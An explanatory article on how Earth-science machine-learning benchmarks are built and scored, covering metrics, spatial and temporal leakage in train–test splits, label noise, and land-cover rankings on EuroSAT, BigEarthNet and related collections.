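# Benchmark datasets in Earth and environmental science: how they are built and what they have shown in climate and land-surface modelling

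## What is a benchmark dataset, and what does its leaderboard measure?

A benchmark dataset is a published task with fixed data, a fixed split into training and test sets, and a fixed metric. Researchers use it to compare models. Because every model is scored on the same examples in the same way, they can attribute differences in scores to the models. Machine-learning researchers worked this way first with MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and later with ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Earth and environmental scientists now use benchmarks for mapping land cover, forecasting weather, estimating crop yields and imitating climate simulations that require a lot of computing.

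The task specifies what goes into a model and what should come out. Researchers fit the model to the training set, compare versions of it (with more or fewer layers, for instance) on a validation set, and use the test set only to score the finished model. They need a separate validation set because repeated tuning gradually fits a model to the data used for tuning, as Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) point out in *WeatherBench*, a benchmark for global weather forecasting. They reserved 2017 and 2018 for testing and validated their own models on 2016. They also advised others to validate on a long continuous period instead of random dates, since the weather at one hour closely resembles the weather at the next.

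The remaining parts are the baseline and the leaderboard. The baseline is a simple or established method whose score gives readers a point of comparison. The leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on the test set.

### From satellite image to ranked score

Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, built a small benchmark that shows all the steps in building one. They started with images from Sentinel-2A, a European satellite that records 13 bands of visible and infrared light at resolutions as fine as 10 metres per pixel. They chose scenes with little cloud over cities in 34 European countries and cut out 27,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each about 640 metres on a side. They used the European Urban Atlas, a land-use map, to give each patch one of ten labels, such as forest, highway, river, annual crop or residential buildings. They then checked every patch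 by hand several times and removed those that were mislabelled or full of snow or ice.

The task is to name the class of a patch. With 80% of each class for training and 20% for testing, a model learns from about 21,600 patches and faces about 5,400 new ones. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of test patches that the model classifies correctly. Helber and colleagues tried several methods on the red, green and blue bands, and repeated the exercise with different shares of the data for training:

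| Method | 10% for training | 20% for training | 80% for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of visual words (best version) | 65.62 | 67.26 | 70.05 |
| Two-layer neural network | 75.88 | 79.84 | 87.96 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.37 | 90.97 | 96.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.06 | 88.53 | 96.43 |

The bag of visual words is an older technique that counts recurring local textures. The other three models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are much deeper than the third network, which has two layers. ResNet-50 ranks first when 80% of the data is used for training, but last among the networks when 10% is used. A benchmark has to fix the split because the ranking depends partly on it.

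When Helber and colleagues pretrained the two deep networks on ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 reached 98.57% and GoogLeNet 98.18%. A leaderboard would rank them first and second, though the difference is about 21 patches out of 5,400. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) put the usual variation between repeated training runs at around one percentage point, more than twice this gap. The step from 70% to 96% clearly reflects better methods, but the 0.39-point difference between the two networks may not.

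The training and test sets are split by class, not by location, so patches from the same city can appear in both, and nearby places tend to look alike. An accuracy of 98.57% on such patches therefore does not estimate how well the network would map a city in Africa.

### The common metrics

When the target is a quantity such as temperature, the usual metric is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For n predictions f and true values o,

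RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ]

Suppose the temperature on four days was 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C, and a model predicted 11, 12, 13 and 18 °C. The errors are 1, 0, −1 and 2 °C. Their squares average 1.5, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 1.22 °C. Squaring gives larger errors more weight, so the 2 °C error accounts for two-thirds of the total squared error. Global benchmarks usually also weight errors by area, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Rasp and colleagues weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude, so a cell at 60° counts half as much as one at the equator.

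R² relates the squared error to how much the true values vary around their own mean ō:

R² = 1 − Σ (oᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ (oᵢ − ō)²

For the four days, R² is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the mean, and negative values are possible. Some papers use the same symbol for the squared correlation, which here is 0.83. Adding ten degrees to every prediction would leave the squared correlation at 0.83 but lower R² as defined above to −21.3.

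A skill score replaces the mean with any reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the reference)

A skill score can be interpreted only if its reference forecast is named, as the WeatherBench baselines show. For three-day forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa, roughly the height of the pressure surface about 5.5 km up, the RMSE is 816 m²/s² for weekly climatology (the long-term average for that week of the year), 626 for a simple convolutional network, and 154 for the operational physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network's skill is 1 − 626/816 = 0.23 relative to climatology but −3.06 relative to the ECMWF model, whose own skill relative to climatology is 0.81. At five days, the network's error rises to 757 and its skill relative to climatology falls to 0.07.

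Accuracy is the obvious metric for classification, but it can mislead when some classes are much more common than others. It works tolerably for EuroSAT, where each class has 2,000 to 3,000 patches, but real landscapes are rarely so even. Suppose a flood map has 950 dry pixels and 50 flooded ones. Model A labels every pixel dry, so it is 95% accurate but useless for finding floods. Model B finds 40 of the 50 flooded pixels and raises 60 false alarms, so it is only 93% accurate.

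Two other metrics leave out the easy dry pixels. Both use the true positives (TP, flooded pixels that the model finds), the false positives (FP, false alarms) and the false negatives (FN, flooded pixels that it misses):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right, 0.40 for B) and recall (the share of flooded pixels found, 0.80). IoU stands for intersection over union: the area where the predicted and true flood overlap, divided by the area that either covers. For B, F1 is 80/150 = 0.53 and IoU is 40/110 = 0.36. To get one number for a whole map, researchers often average the IoU over classes, and here a small choice decides the winner:

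| Metric | Model A (all dry) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| F1, flooded class | 0 | 0.53 |
| IoU, flooded class | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mean IoU, both classes equal | 0.475 | 0.645 |
| Mean IoU, weighted by class size | 0.903 | 0.899 |

Corley and colleagues list this very choice, equal or weighted averaging, among the details that differ between papers reporting on the same dataset.

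All of these metrics judge a single prediction. Forecasts that give probabilities need scores of their own.

### What counts as the truth

A test score measures how far a model's output is from the data that the benchmark's makers accept as true. In this field, those data come from human or administrative labels, instruments, reanalysis or simulations, all of which have errors that affect the score.

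Labels contain mistakes, and experts disagree about them. *Challenges and Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning in the Atmospheric Sciences* (Dueben, Schultz and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem particularly acute in meteorology and cites work on how population affects tornado reports in the United States. A model trained on such reports can reproduce the reporting bias, and if the test labels share that bias, reproducing it raises the model's score.

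Instrument readings don't rely on human judgement, but their reliability varies from site to site unless someone calibrates the whole network. A reading also reflects the sensor's immediate surroundings, so it may poorly represent the average over a grid cell many kilometres wide. Some conditions go unrecorded, such as those on the ground when cloud hides it from a satellite.

Reanalysis fills such gaps with a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from ECMWF. Where observations constrain the reconstruction only weakly, the forecast model's errors remain. Rasp and colleagues included ERA5 rainfall in WeatherBench but urged caution, because reanalysis rainfall often differs widely from measurements. Even for well-observed variables, the reference is one estimate among several. For example, the operational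 ECMWF forecast has an error above zero against ERA5 at the moment it starts, because it starts from a different analysis of the same weather.

When a benchmark is built from simulations, the reference data are the output of a physics-based model, and the machine-learning task is to reproduce that output with less computation. These data can be complete and exact as a record of the model's output and still be wrong about nature. Stevenson, Mak and colleagues (2026) showed this error in *ThousandWorlds*, using about 1,700 simulations of potentially habitable planets from five climate models. Two models of equal quality can produce systematically different climates for an identical planet. Settings that the original modellers chose but did not consistently document add further variation, which an emulator cannot predict from its inputs. Stevenson and colleagues therefore divide an emulator's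 RMSE by the RMSE between two climate models for the same planet. A ratio below 1 means that the emulator's error is smaller than the disagreement between the climate models, so a further gain in the score is little evidence that the emulator better predicts the planet's real climate.

### Intercomparisons and leaderboards

Climate scientists compared models systematically long before they had leaderboards. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) of 1989 was the first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models. Every group ran its atmosphere model with the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so that researchers could compare the results with each other and with observations. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) still uses this design. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues,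 2025) describes CMIP's current, seventh phase.

A group that wants to take part in CMIP must run an AMIP simulation and four more with a moving ocean: the pre-industrial climate, the historical period, a rise in carbon dioxide of 1% a year until it has quadrupled, and a sudden quadrupling. Nobody has observed a quadrupling, so the last two can't be checked against observations. Researchers use them to see how much the models differ and to look for the causes. Unlike a machine-learning benchmark, which ranks models on a fixed test set, an intercomparison sets a fixed experiment and produces an archive of output that others can examine for years.

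*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) applied the older practice of model intercomparison to machine-learned climate models. Six groups submitted eight models. The rules limited training to ERA5 data for 1979–2014 and kept 2015–2024 for testing, as a benchmark would. But the organisers looked at average biases, trends, the response to El Niño, variability over time, and behaviour over oceans 2 and 4 °C warmer than observed, for which no definitive truth exists. They also excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs, because a model can use its steady rise to identify the date and so learn when particular El Niños happened. The models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional climate model, though some underestimated the warming, and their results diverged over the warmer oceans.

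In a follow-up study, *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models simulate cooling in the lower stratosphere, although they receive no information about the carbon dioxide and ozone changes that cause it. One model reproduces the regular reversal of winds in the tropical stratosphere during its training years but not afterwards. A good match with the record can thus come from correlations in the training data. A ranking on past temperatures would not reveal this; detecting it requires a further check on physical consistency or on later years.

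### Why researchers wanted shared benchmarks

Before 2020, the few groups that tried to forecast global weather with machine learning had no common benchmark. In a review of this work, Rasp and colleagues found that Dueben and Bauer (2018) used ERA5 for 2010–2017 on a coarse 6-degree grid. Scher (2018) and Scher and Messori (2019) treated the output of simplified climate models as reality. Weyn and colleagues (2019) used a different reanalysis, for 1979–2010, on a finer grid and only for the northern hemisphere. Because of these differences, the papers' error figures cannot be compared. WeatherBench supplied one dataset, one test period and one main metric.

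Drawing on this experience, Dueben and colleagues regarded four features of a benchmark dataset as essential: open data with a designated test set, a clear problem that matters to atmospheric scientists, code for loading the data, and a metric provided as both a formula and code, since small differences in calculation can change a score. They recommended four more where useful: a simple worked solution, code for the main plots and diagnostics, tests of physical consistency or robustness, and a measurement of how much computing a solution needs.

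Dueben and colleagues also distinguished scientific benchmarks from competitions. Competitions usually score entries on data that the organisers keep private. Scientific benchmarks publish all their data, including the test set, and rely on researchers to report their own results, so researchers can choose a model by its test score. When Dueben and colleagues wrote, the WeatherBench leaderboard had eight entries, five of them from the original WeatherBench paper. They were already worried about "benchmark islands", chains of papers that raise a score without helping the intended application.

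Earth science no longer lacks datasets and benchmarks, but results are still hard to compare across papers. *Earth Science Foundation Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 datasets and benchmarks, which cover tasks and data as varied as storm imagery, earthquake recordings, drone photographs of floods and the checking of written claims about climate. Corley and colleagues audited 152 papers on geospatial foundation models (large models pretrained on satellite images for reuse in many tasks) and their predecessors. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. EuroSAT was the most popular, but the top three together made up only 10.6% of all evaluations, and about a third of the papers used none of the top ten.

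Even papers that use the same dataset can report different results for the same model. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for nominally the same model, benchmark, metric and protocol. Most results agreed closely, with a median gap of 0.1 points, but in 47 cases they differed by five points or more. For the model CROMA on mapping cashew plantations, one paper reports a mean IoU of 30.1 and another 62.2, and neither gives enough detail to explain the gap. Authors may have copied a number from a paper that used a different split, or rerun a rival's model with less tuning than they gave their own. Corley and colleagues want papers to mark every copied number and all developers to run a common testing program, like those that language-model developers already have. They acknowledge that a fixed core of tests can lead to overfitting, so they propose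 revising it regularly and adding test data from other regions and periods.

*MMEarth-Bench* (2026), which introduces five new global datasets, notes that many collections for satellite-image models combine existing datasets and keep the original splits. These collections therefore inherit any weakness in how the data were first divided.

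## How should test data be held out when neighbouring places and dates are alike?

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test data. That works for photographs of unrelated objects, but nearby places tend to have similar values (spatial autocorrelation), and so do nearby dates. After a random split, most test points therefore have a close neighbour in the training data. This leaks information about the test set into training, so the score overstates how well the model would perform in more distant places or at later dates.

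### How much leaks from a neighbour

Suppose the correlation between the values at two places is exp(−d/50 km), where d is the distance between them. A training point 5 km from a test point has a correlation of exp(−0.1) = 0.90 with it. The share of variance that one value explains in another is the square of their correlation, so this neighbour explains about 82% of the variance. A training point 150 km away has a correlation of exp(−3) = 0.05 and explains about 0.2%.

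A model could exploit this without learning anything about what determines the values. If it copied the value of the nearest training point, its R² would be about 0.81 if that point were 5 km away and −0.90 if it were 150 km away. The model would not need coordinates, because rainfall, temperature and elevation also vary smoothly and together nearly identify a place. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give the example of a lizard that spread across an archipelago from a single source, so neighbouring islands have similar populations. A model that predicts the lizard's distribution from climate would use climate as a stand-in for location, even if climate had no effect on the lizard.

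Holding out random dates causes the same problem, because it tests how well a model fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts. Suppose that departures from the seasonal average temperature have a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, 0.64 over two days, and so on. If researchers hold out random days, a test day often has a training day on either side, and those two days explain 78% of its variance. A forecast ten days ahead can use only past data, and today's temperature explains about 1% of the variance at that range.

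### Effective sample size

Autocorrelation also makes a test set smaller than it looks. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an average as precise as the correlated ones do. For n observations with equal variance and an average correlation ρ̄ between pairs,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ̄]

For example, a test set might have 100 points in ten widely separated clusters of ten, with model errors that have a correlation of 0.90 within a cluster and zero between clusters. Each point shares a cluster with 9 of the other 99, so the mean correlation between points, ρ̄, is 9 × 0.90 / 99 = 0.082. The effective sample size, n_eff, is then 100/9.1, or about 11, which is little more than one independent point per cluster.

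Moving the test points away from the training points stops the leakage but does not increase the effective sample size. A benchmark that holds out one region can have thousands of test pixels but only a few independent tests, because neighbouring pixels are alike.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of carbon in tropical forests had good validation statistics but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected the validation. They followed the same general method with an unusually large set of field data, which came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in 113 logging concessions across five countries. They converted the measurements to biomass per hectare, averaged them over 1-km pixels and kept 28,225 pixels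 after filtering. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. Ploton and colleagues first used ordinary cross-validation, in which they divided the pixels at random into ten groups, or folds, and predicted each with a model trained on the other nine. Then they grouped the pixels into 44 geographic clusters, each at most 150 km across, and predicted each cluster from the others.

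| Method | R² (squared correlation) | RMSE, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | n/a | 82 |

On unseen clusters, the model's skill relative to the training mean is 1 − 77.5/82, or about 0.05.

Ploton and colleagues also predicted single pixels after removing all training pixels within a chosen radius. R² fell from about 0.50 with no buffer to roughly 0.15 at 50 km and almost nothing beyond 100 km. A random forest given only longitude and latitude did about as well at every distance. The 36 predictors could also be used to locate a pixel to within about 25 km, which suggests that the original model was mostly predicting biomass from location. A routine check for spatial patterns in the errors would have missed this, because the errors from the random folds showed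 none.

They found something similar in a published global map of soil nematodes. Its makers had reported an R² of 0.86 using 73 predictors and random folds. A model using only coordinates reached 0.80. Such maps may be as good as ordinary spatial interpolation close to the measurements, but the high R² is no evidence that the predictors work anywhere else.

### Matching the split to the intended use

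Roberts and colleagues advise modellers to measure how far autocorrelation extends in the raw data, then decide what the model will have to predict, and only then split the data. Each common way of splitting simulates a different use of the model.

**Spatial blocks** suit a model that will fill large gaps in a survey. The researcher cuts the study area into blocks and assigns each whole block to training or testing. Roberts and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, where they could find the true error by applying each model to the other 99 landscapes. Random splits underestimated the error, and blocks came much closer to it. The blocks had to be substantially larger than the range of autocorrelation in the model's errors, about ten cells, because points on either side of a boundary are still neighbours. Scattering each fold's blocks across the area also helps,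 since every fold then covers a range of conditions. BigEarthNet, a large collection of labelled satellite images, later switched from its original split to a geographic one to reduce this kind of leakage between training and test data.

**Whole regions or sites** should be held out when a model will be used in a country without labels or a place without instruments. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with 43 elk tracked by satellite. When every animal contributed positions to both training and test data, a model of habitat choice looked outstanding. When they held out whole animals, its scores were lower and far more variable. Readings from a single flux tower, a mast that measures the exchange of gases and heat between land and air, should likewise not be split between training and test data. FLUXtrapolation, a benchmark built on data from such towers, has three scenarios for different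 kinds of extrapolation.

Training on early years and testing on **later years** imitates forecasting, or using a map some time after its data were collected. In forward chaining, researchers repeat this, adding each tested period to the training data before testing on the next. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) compares several ways of splitting the data for a plant and a migratory fish, and checks them against independent data from later years. Random splits overstated the AUC by up to 0.16. This is a large error, because the AUC is the probability that a model scores a random place where the species occurs above one where it doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

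**Buffers** give the most direct control over the distance between training and test data. The researcher removes all training data within a set radius of a test point, as Ploton and colleagues did, and can vary the radius to see how far from the nearest measurement the model remains useful. In the simulated landscapes, a radius equal to the range of autocorrelation was enough. Buffers take a lot of computing time because every combination of test point and radius needs a new model, and Ploton and colleagues had to fit 16,000. For dates, a gap of some weeks or months between the training and test periods serves the same purpose.

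**Splits by climate** imitate use under unfamiliar conditions, such as those of a warmer future. A researcher might train on cool places and test on hot ones. This alone doesn't prevent leakage, because a cool mountain slope can be right beside a hot valley. In a study of Douglas fir in western North America, Roberts and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more with large geographic blocks than with blocks defined only by climate. Accuracy kept falling as the geographic blocks grew well beyond 220 km, the distance at which the errors stopped being autocorrelated. They suspect the cause is regional differences in competition, disease or local genetic adaptation, none of which were among the predictors.

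### The case against spatial cross-validation

Holding out a region usually removes its climate from the training data too. The model then has to extrapolate to conditions it wasn't trained on, even if its users never need it to. Roberts and colleagues warned that this can make the estimated error too high.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, went further and rejected spatial cross-validation for judging maps. They define map accuracy as the error of one particular map, averaged over all its cells. To estimate it, a surveyor can draw cells at random, measure the true value in each and compare it with the map. This is a probability sample if every cell has some chance of selection and the surveyor knows that chance for the cells drawn. The estimate is unbiased however strong the autocorrelation, because the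 random draw makes the selections independent. Some of the drawn cells will lie beside training points, as some cells of the map do, and a fair sample should include them.

They tested the argument on an area of 928 by 1,642 km in the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth to calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest and estimated its RMSE in several ways, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. A separate probability sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates in every case. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells lay on a regular grid or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic for all three patterns, and the buffered method was severely pessimistic.

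The distances explain much of this. With 500 points scattered at random over that area, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffer removed all training data within 350 km of each test point, so it tested the model at distances that hardly occur on the map. Ploton and colleagues, by contrast, had dense clusters of pixels with large unsampled areas between them. Random folds therefore mostly tested pixels right beside training pixels, while much of the map lay far from any measurement. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data.

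They also object that nobody has explained how validating a "mapping model" differs from validating a map. For benchmarks the difference seems clear enough. A probability sample from the Amazon measures how accurate a map of the Amazon is, but it can't show whether the same model would work in the Congo basin, which a benchmark's users often want to know.

### Matching distances, and the area of applicability

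Most environmental data do not come from probability samples. For such data, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend a family of methods that avoid a fixed choice between random and spatial folds. In the version they tested, the researcher measures how far each cell of the intended map is from its nearest training point. An algorithm then builds folds in which the held-out points are about as far from the remaining training data as the map cells are from the training points. The folds are close to random if the training points cover the map evenly, but whole groups of neighbours end up in the same fold if the points are clustered.

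Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a region outside the mapped one. The matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three. When the samples came from the separate region, every form of cross-validation, including the spatial one, underestimated the error.

A random split is adequate when the training points cover the mapped area evenly and the model will only be used there. Wadoux and colleagues are right that spatial blocks mislead in this case. When the data are clustered, Ploton and colleagues are right to distrust random folds, and matched distances are a better choice than an arbitrary block size. If the model will be used in an entirely new region, the test should leave out whole regions, though the real error may still be larger than the estimate. If there is money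 for a new survey of the mapped area, a probability sample is better than any of these for judging the map.

An average score can still hide places where the model fails. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, discuss whether anyone can assess global maps, both overall and place by place. Their earlier proposal, the area of applicability, marks the part of a map where users can expect the cross-validation score to hold. The calculation has four steps:

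1. Put all predictors on a common scale and weight them by their importance to the model.
2. For each map cell, find the distance to the most similar training point in these predictors, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the cell's dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for each training point, comparing it only with points in other folds. The largest value, apart from outliers, is the threshold.
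4. Exclude every map cell whose index is above the threshold.

Suppose the average distance between training points is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.5. A cell at a distance of 0.6 from its most similar training point has an index of 0.3 and is inside the area. A cell at a distance of 1.8 has an index of 0.9 and is outside.

The choice of folds affects both the score and the area of applicability. With random folds on clustered data, each held-out point closely resembles some training point, so the threshold is low and the model gets a high score that applies to a small area. Spatial folds give a lower score for a larger area. In the Amazon experiment, the estimated errors came closer to the true ones when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only cells inside the area of applicability. But the method compares only the predictors that the model uses, so it can't detect a region with familiar climate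 and vegetation where something unmeasured, such as a tree disease, changes the outcome.

### The same models on a random and a geographic test set

*MMEarth-Bench* has both a random and a geographic test set for the same tasks. Models use satellite images and other data to predict biomass, three soil properties, or which of 100 mammal species have ranges that include a tile about 1.3 km wide. The geographic test set contains all the tiles in Africa, chosen because field data there are often scarce and people apply models trained elsewhere. The remaining tiles are split at random into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. No two tiles overlap, but a random test tile can still be close to a training tile.

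The benchmark's makers compared eight pretrained models and two that they trained from scratch. The table gives R² for biomass and soil, and mean average precision for species. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks tiles where a species occurs above tiles where it doesn't. The last column shows how closely the order of the ten models agrees between the two test sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

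| Task | Best model, random test set | Its random score | Its score in Africa | Best score in Africa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | MPMAE | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Soil nitrogen | TerraMind | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Soil organic carbon | Galileo | 0.48 | −1.32 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Soil pH | TerraMind | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mammal species | Copernicus-FM | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

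In Africa, all scores except those for biomass drop sharply. The species result looks like the leakage that Ploton and colleagues described. The three models that receive each tile's coordinates are the only ones that score 0.99 on the random test set. The labels come from range maps, which outline continuous areas, so a model with coordinates can learn the outlines and fill in the missing tiles. That doesn't help on a continent with no labels in the training data.

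For organic carbon, part of the drop in R² comes from the metric, which measures errors relative to the variation in the data. Values vary much less in Africa, with a standard deviation of 43 g/kg against 112 in the random test set. Copernicus-FM's R² falls from 0.47 to 0.07 even though its RMSE improves from about 81 to 42 g/kg. The average is also lower in Africa, at 25 g/kg against 81 in the training data, so predicting the training average everywhere there would give an R² of −1.67. Copernicus-FM does much better than this, so some of what it learned carries over, but Galileo does only slightly better. The models fail more clearly on nitrogen, where predicting the training average gives an R² of −0.15 and the best model reaches only 0.02.

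The overall ranking changes less than the scores. Averaged over all tasks, the same five models take the top five places on both the random and African test sets, and the rank correlation is 0.88. Their order changes, however, with a model trained from scratch on all 12 kinds of input data dropping from first to fourth and MPMAE rising from fifth to second. Rankings on single tasks can change much more. On soil pH, the model trained from scratch is second on the random test set, with an R² of 0.65, and last in Africa, with an R² of −0.18. A random split was therefore good enough here to separate strong models from weak ones, but unreliable for choosing among the strong models for a given task in Africa. Even the African ranking is uncertain for soil, because those test sets contain only 232 to 349 tiles and autocorrelation makes the effective number smaller.

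## Do land-cover rankings hold in regions the models have not seen?

Few studies have scored the same land-cover models both near their training data and in a new region. In the clearest comparison, *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024), all 14 models lost 45% to 67% of their score in the new region. The same five models ranked highest in both regions, but the order of the other nine changed almost completely. Most published rankings rest on weaker evidence. Two of the most widely used datasets, EuroSAT and BigEarthNet, cover only Europe, and their original splits put test images close to training images.

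### EuroSAT has little left to rank

Helber and colleagues reached 98.57% accuracy on EuroSAT in 2017, and a later pretrained model, MTP, passed 99%. On a test set of 5,400 images, 98.5% accuracy means 81 mistakes and 99% means 54. Even if the images were independent, an accuracy of 98.5% would vary by about 0.3 points either way between test sets of this size.

*GEO-Bench* (Lacoste, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 12 satellite-image tasks, tried to make EuroSAT harder by cutting its training set to 2,000 images, but most models still scored very high. The gaps between models widened when the training data was cut further, so EuroSAT can still help to show how few labels a model needs. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) left EuroSAT out because most well-trained models exceed 98% on it. A dataset can also be too hard to be useful for ranking models. *GEO-Bench*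 dropped one on species distributions because every model did equally badly.

### BigEarthNet and its revision

In *BigEarthNet*, Sumbul, Charfuelan and colleagues (2019) built a larger and harder dataset. They took 125 Sentinel-2 scenes, called tiles, from ten European countries between June 2017 and May 2018 and cut them into 590,326 patches of 120 by 120 pixels, each 1.2 km on a side. The labels came from CORINE, a land-cover map of Europe that most countries produce by interpreting satellite images by eye. Each patch is labelled with every class the map shows in it, usually no more than five of the 43. The classes are very uneven, with mixed forest in 217,119 patches but burnt areas in only 328. For their first experiments, they removed 70,987 patches covered by snow, cloud or shadow and split the rest at random into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data.

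Some of the 43 classes, such as irrigated fields, are hard to recognise in a single satellite image. *BigEarthNet-MM* (Sumbul, de Wall and colleagues, 2021) therefore reduced the list to 19, keeping ten classes, merging 22 others into nine and dropping 11, including airports and burnt areas. It also added a radar image from the Sentinel-1 satellites to each patch.

*reBEN* (Clasen, Hackel and colleagues, 2024) reported more serious faults. The labels came from a preliminary version of the 2018 map, which later updates corrected. For example, one patch of sea was labelled "urban fabric", and another patch with both houses and pasture was labelled only as pasture. The recommended split used a grid that left training and test patches close together, and where neighbouring tiles overlap, the same ground could appear in two sets.

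The revised dataset takes its labels from the corrected map and its images from newer software for removing atmospheric effects. Clasen and colleagues also dropped six tiles that failed quality checks and all patches with labels for less than 75% of their area. That left 549,488 patches. They then divided each tile into three nested zones:

- an outer frame with half the area, for training
- a second frame inside it with a quarter of the area, for validation
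- a central square with the remaining quarter, for testing.

A Sentinel-2 tile is about 110 km wide. The central square is half as wide as the tile, and the outer edge of the validation frame is √0.5 = 0.707 times as wide. The frame is therefore a band (0.707 − 0.5)/2 × 110 km, or about 11 km, wide. It separates the training and test patches within a tile, so a model can no longer benefit from training on a test patch's immediate neighbours. But every tile still supplies training, validation and test patches, so the split doesn't test a model in a new region.

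Clasen and colleagues did not compare the same model on both versions, so it is unclear how much the old split inflated scores. ResNet-50 had an average F2 of 67.2% over the 19 classes in the 2021 experiments, and has an average F1 of 64.9% on the revised data. The difference of 2.3 points does not measure leakage, because F2 gives more weight to recall than F1, and the labels, images and training procedure also changed.

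The revised dataset leaves more room for improvement than EuroSAT, but it doesn't separate current networks much better. Eight networks given both radar and optical images have average F1 scores between 62.5% and 64.9%. ResNet-50, one of the oldest designs in the comparison, has the highest F1 score. The larger ResNet-101 is ahead on average precision, at 70.9% against 70.8%.

### How a wrong map limits the score

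The corrected CORINE map still contains label noise, which means errors in the training or test labels. According to its validation report, which Sumbul and colleagues cite, the map is about 85% accurate. Some errors occur because the map's rules exclude any area smaller than 25 hectares. A BigEarthNet patch covers 144 hectares, so a village or lake could fill a sixth of it and still be missing from the labels.

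Suppose a test set has 1,000 patches, each labelled from the map, and the map is wrong for 150 of them. Model A identifies every patch correctly. It agrees with the map on 850 patches, so its score is 85%.

Model B was trained on the same map and has learned some of its mistakes. For instance, 100 of the 150 mislabelled patches might be small villages that the map shows as pasture and B also classifies as pasture. B correctly classifies the other 50, along with 830 of the 850 correctly labelled patches.

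| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the map (benchmark score) | 85% | 93% |
| Agreement with the ground (true accuracy) | 100% | 88% |

B would rank eight points ahead of A on a leaderboard, although B makes 120 real mistakes and A makes none. A model can score above 85% on such a test set only by reproducing some of the map's errors.

Random label errors distort the ranking less than systematic ones because models can't learn to predict them. With ten classes and 15% of labels wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 77%, and one right 80% of the time would score about 68%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to about eight, so it is harder to distinguish from chance.

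Researchers could clean the land-cover labels in a small test set by hand, although cleaning all half a million would be impractical. *BigEarthNet.txt* (2026), which adds captions and questions to the revised images, takes a similar approach to its captions. A language model rewrote some of them and may have invented details, so the paper introduces a separate benchmark of 1,082 test image pairs whose captions passed a manual check.

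### Scoring one model on many datasets

A model may lead on one dataset because it happens to suit that dataset's resolution or labels. Developers of foundation models therefore increasingly test them on collections of datasets. These models have an encoder, which turns an image into numerical features. For each task, researchers add a decoder, a smaller network that turns the features into labels or a map. They can freeze the encoder and train only the decoder on the task's data, or fine-tune the whole model.

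| | GEO-Bench (2023) | PANGAEA (2024) | GEO-Bench-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 11 | 19 |
| Whole-image classification | yes | no | yes |
| Object detection | no | no | yes |
| Encoder in the main comparison | fine-tuned | frozen | fine-tuned |
| Tuning for each model and dataset | up to 16 trials | mostly fixed settings | up to 16 trials |

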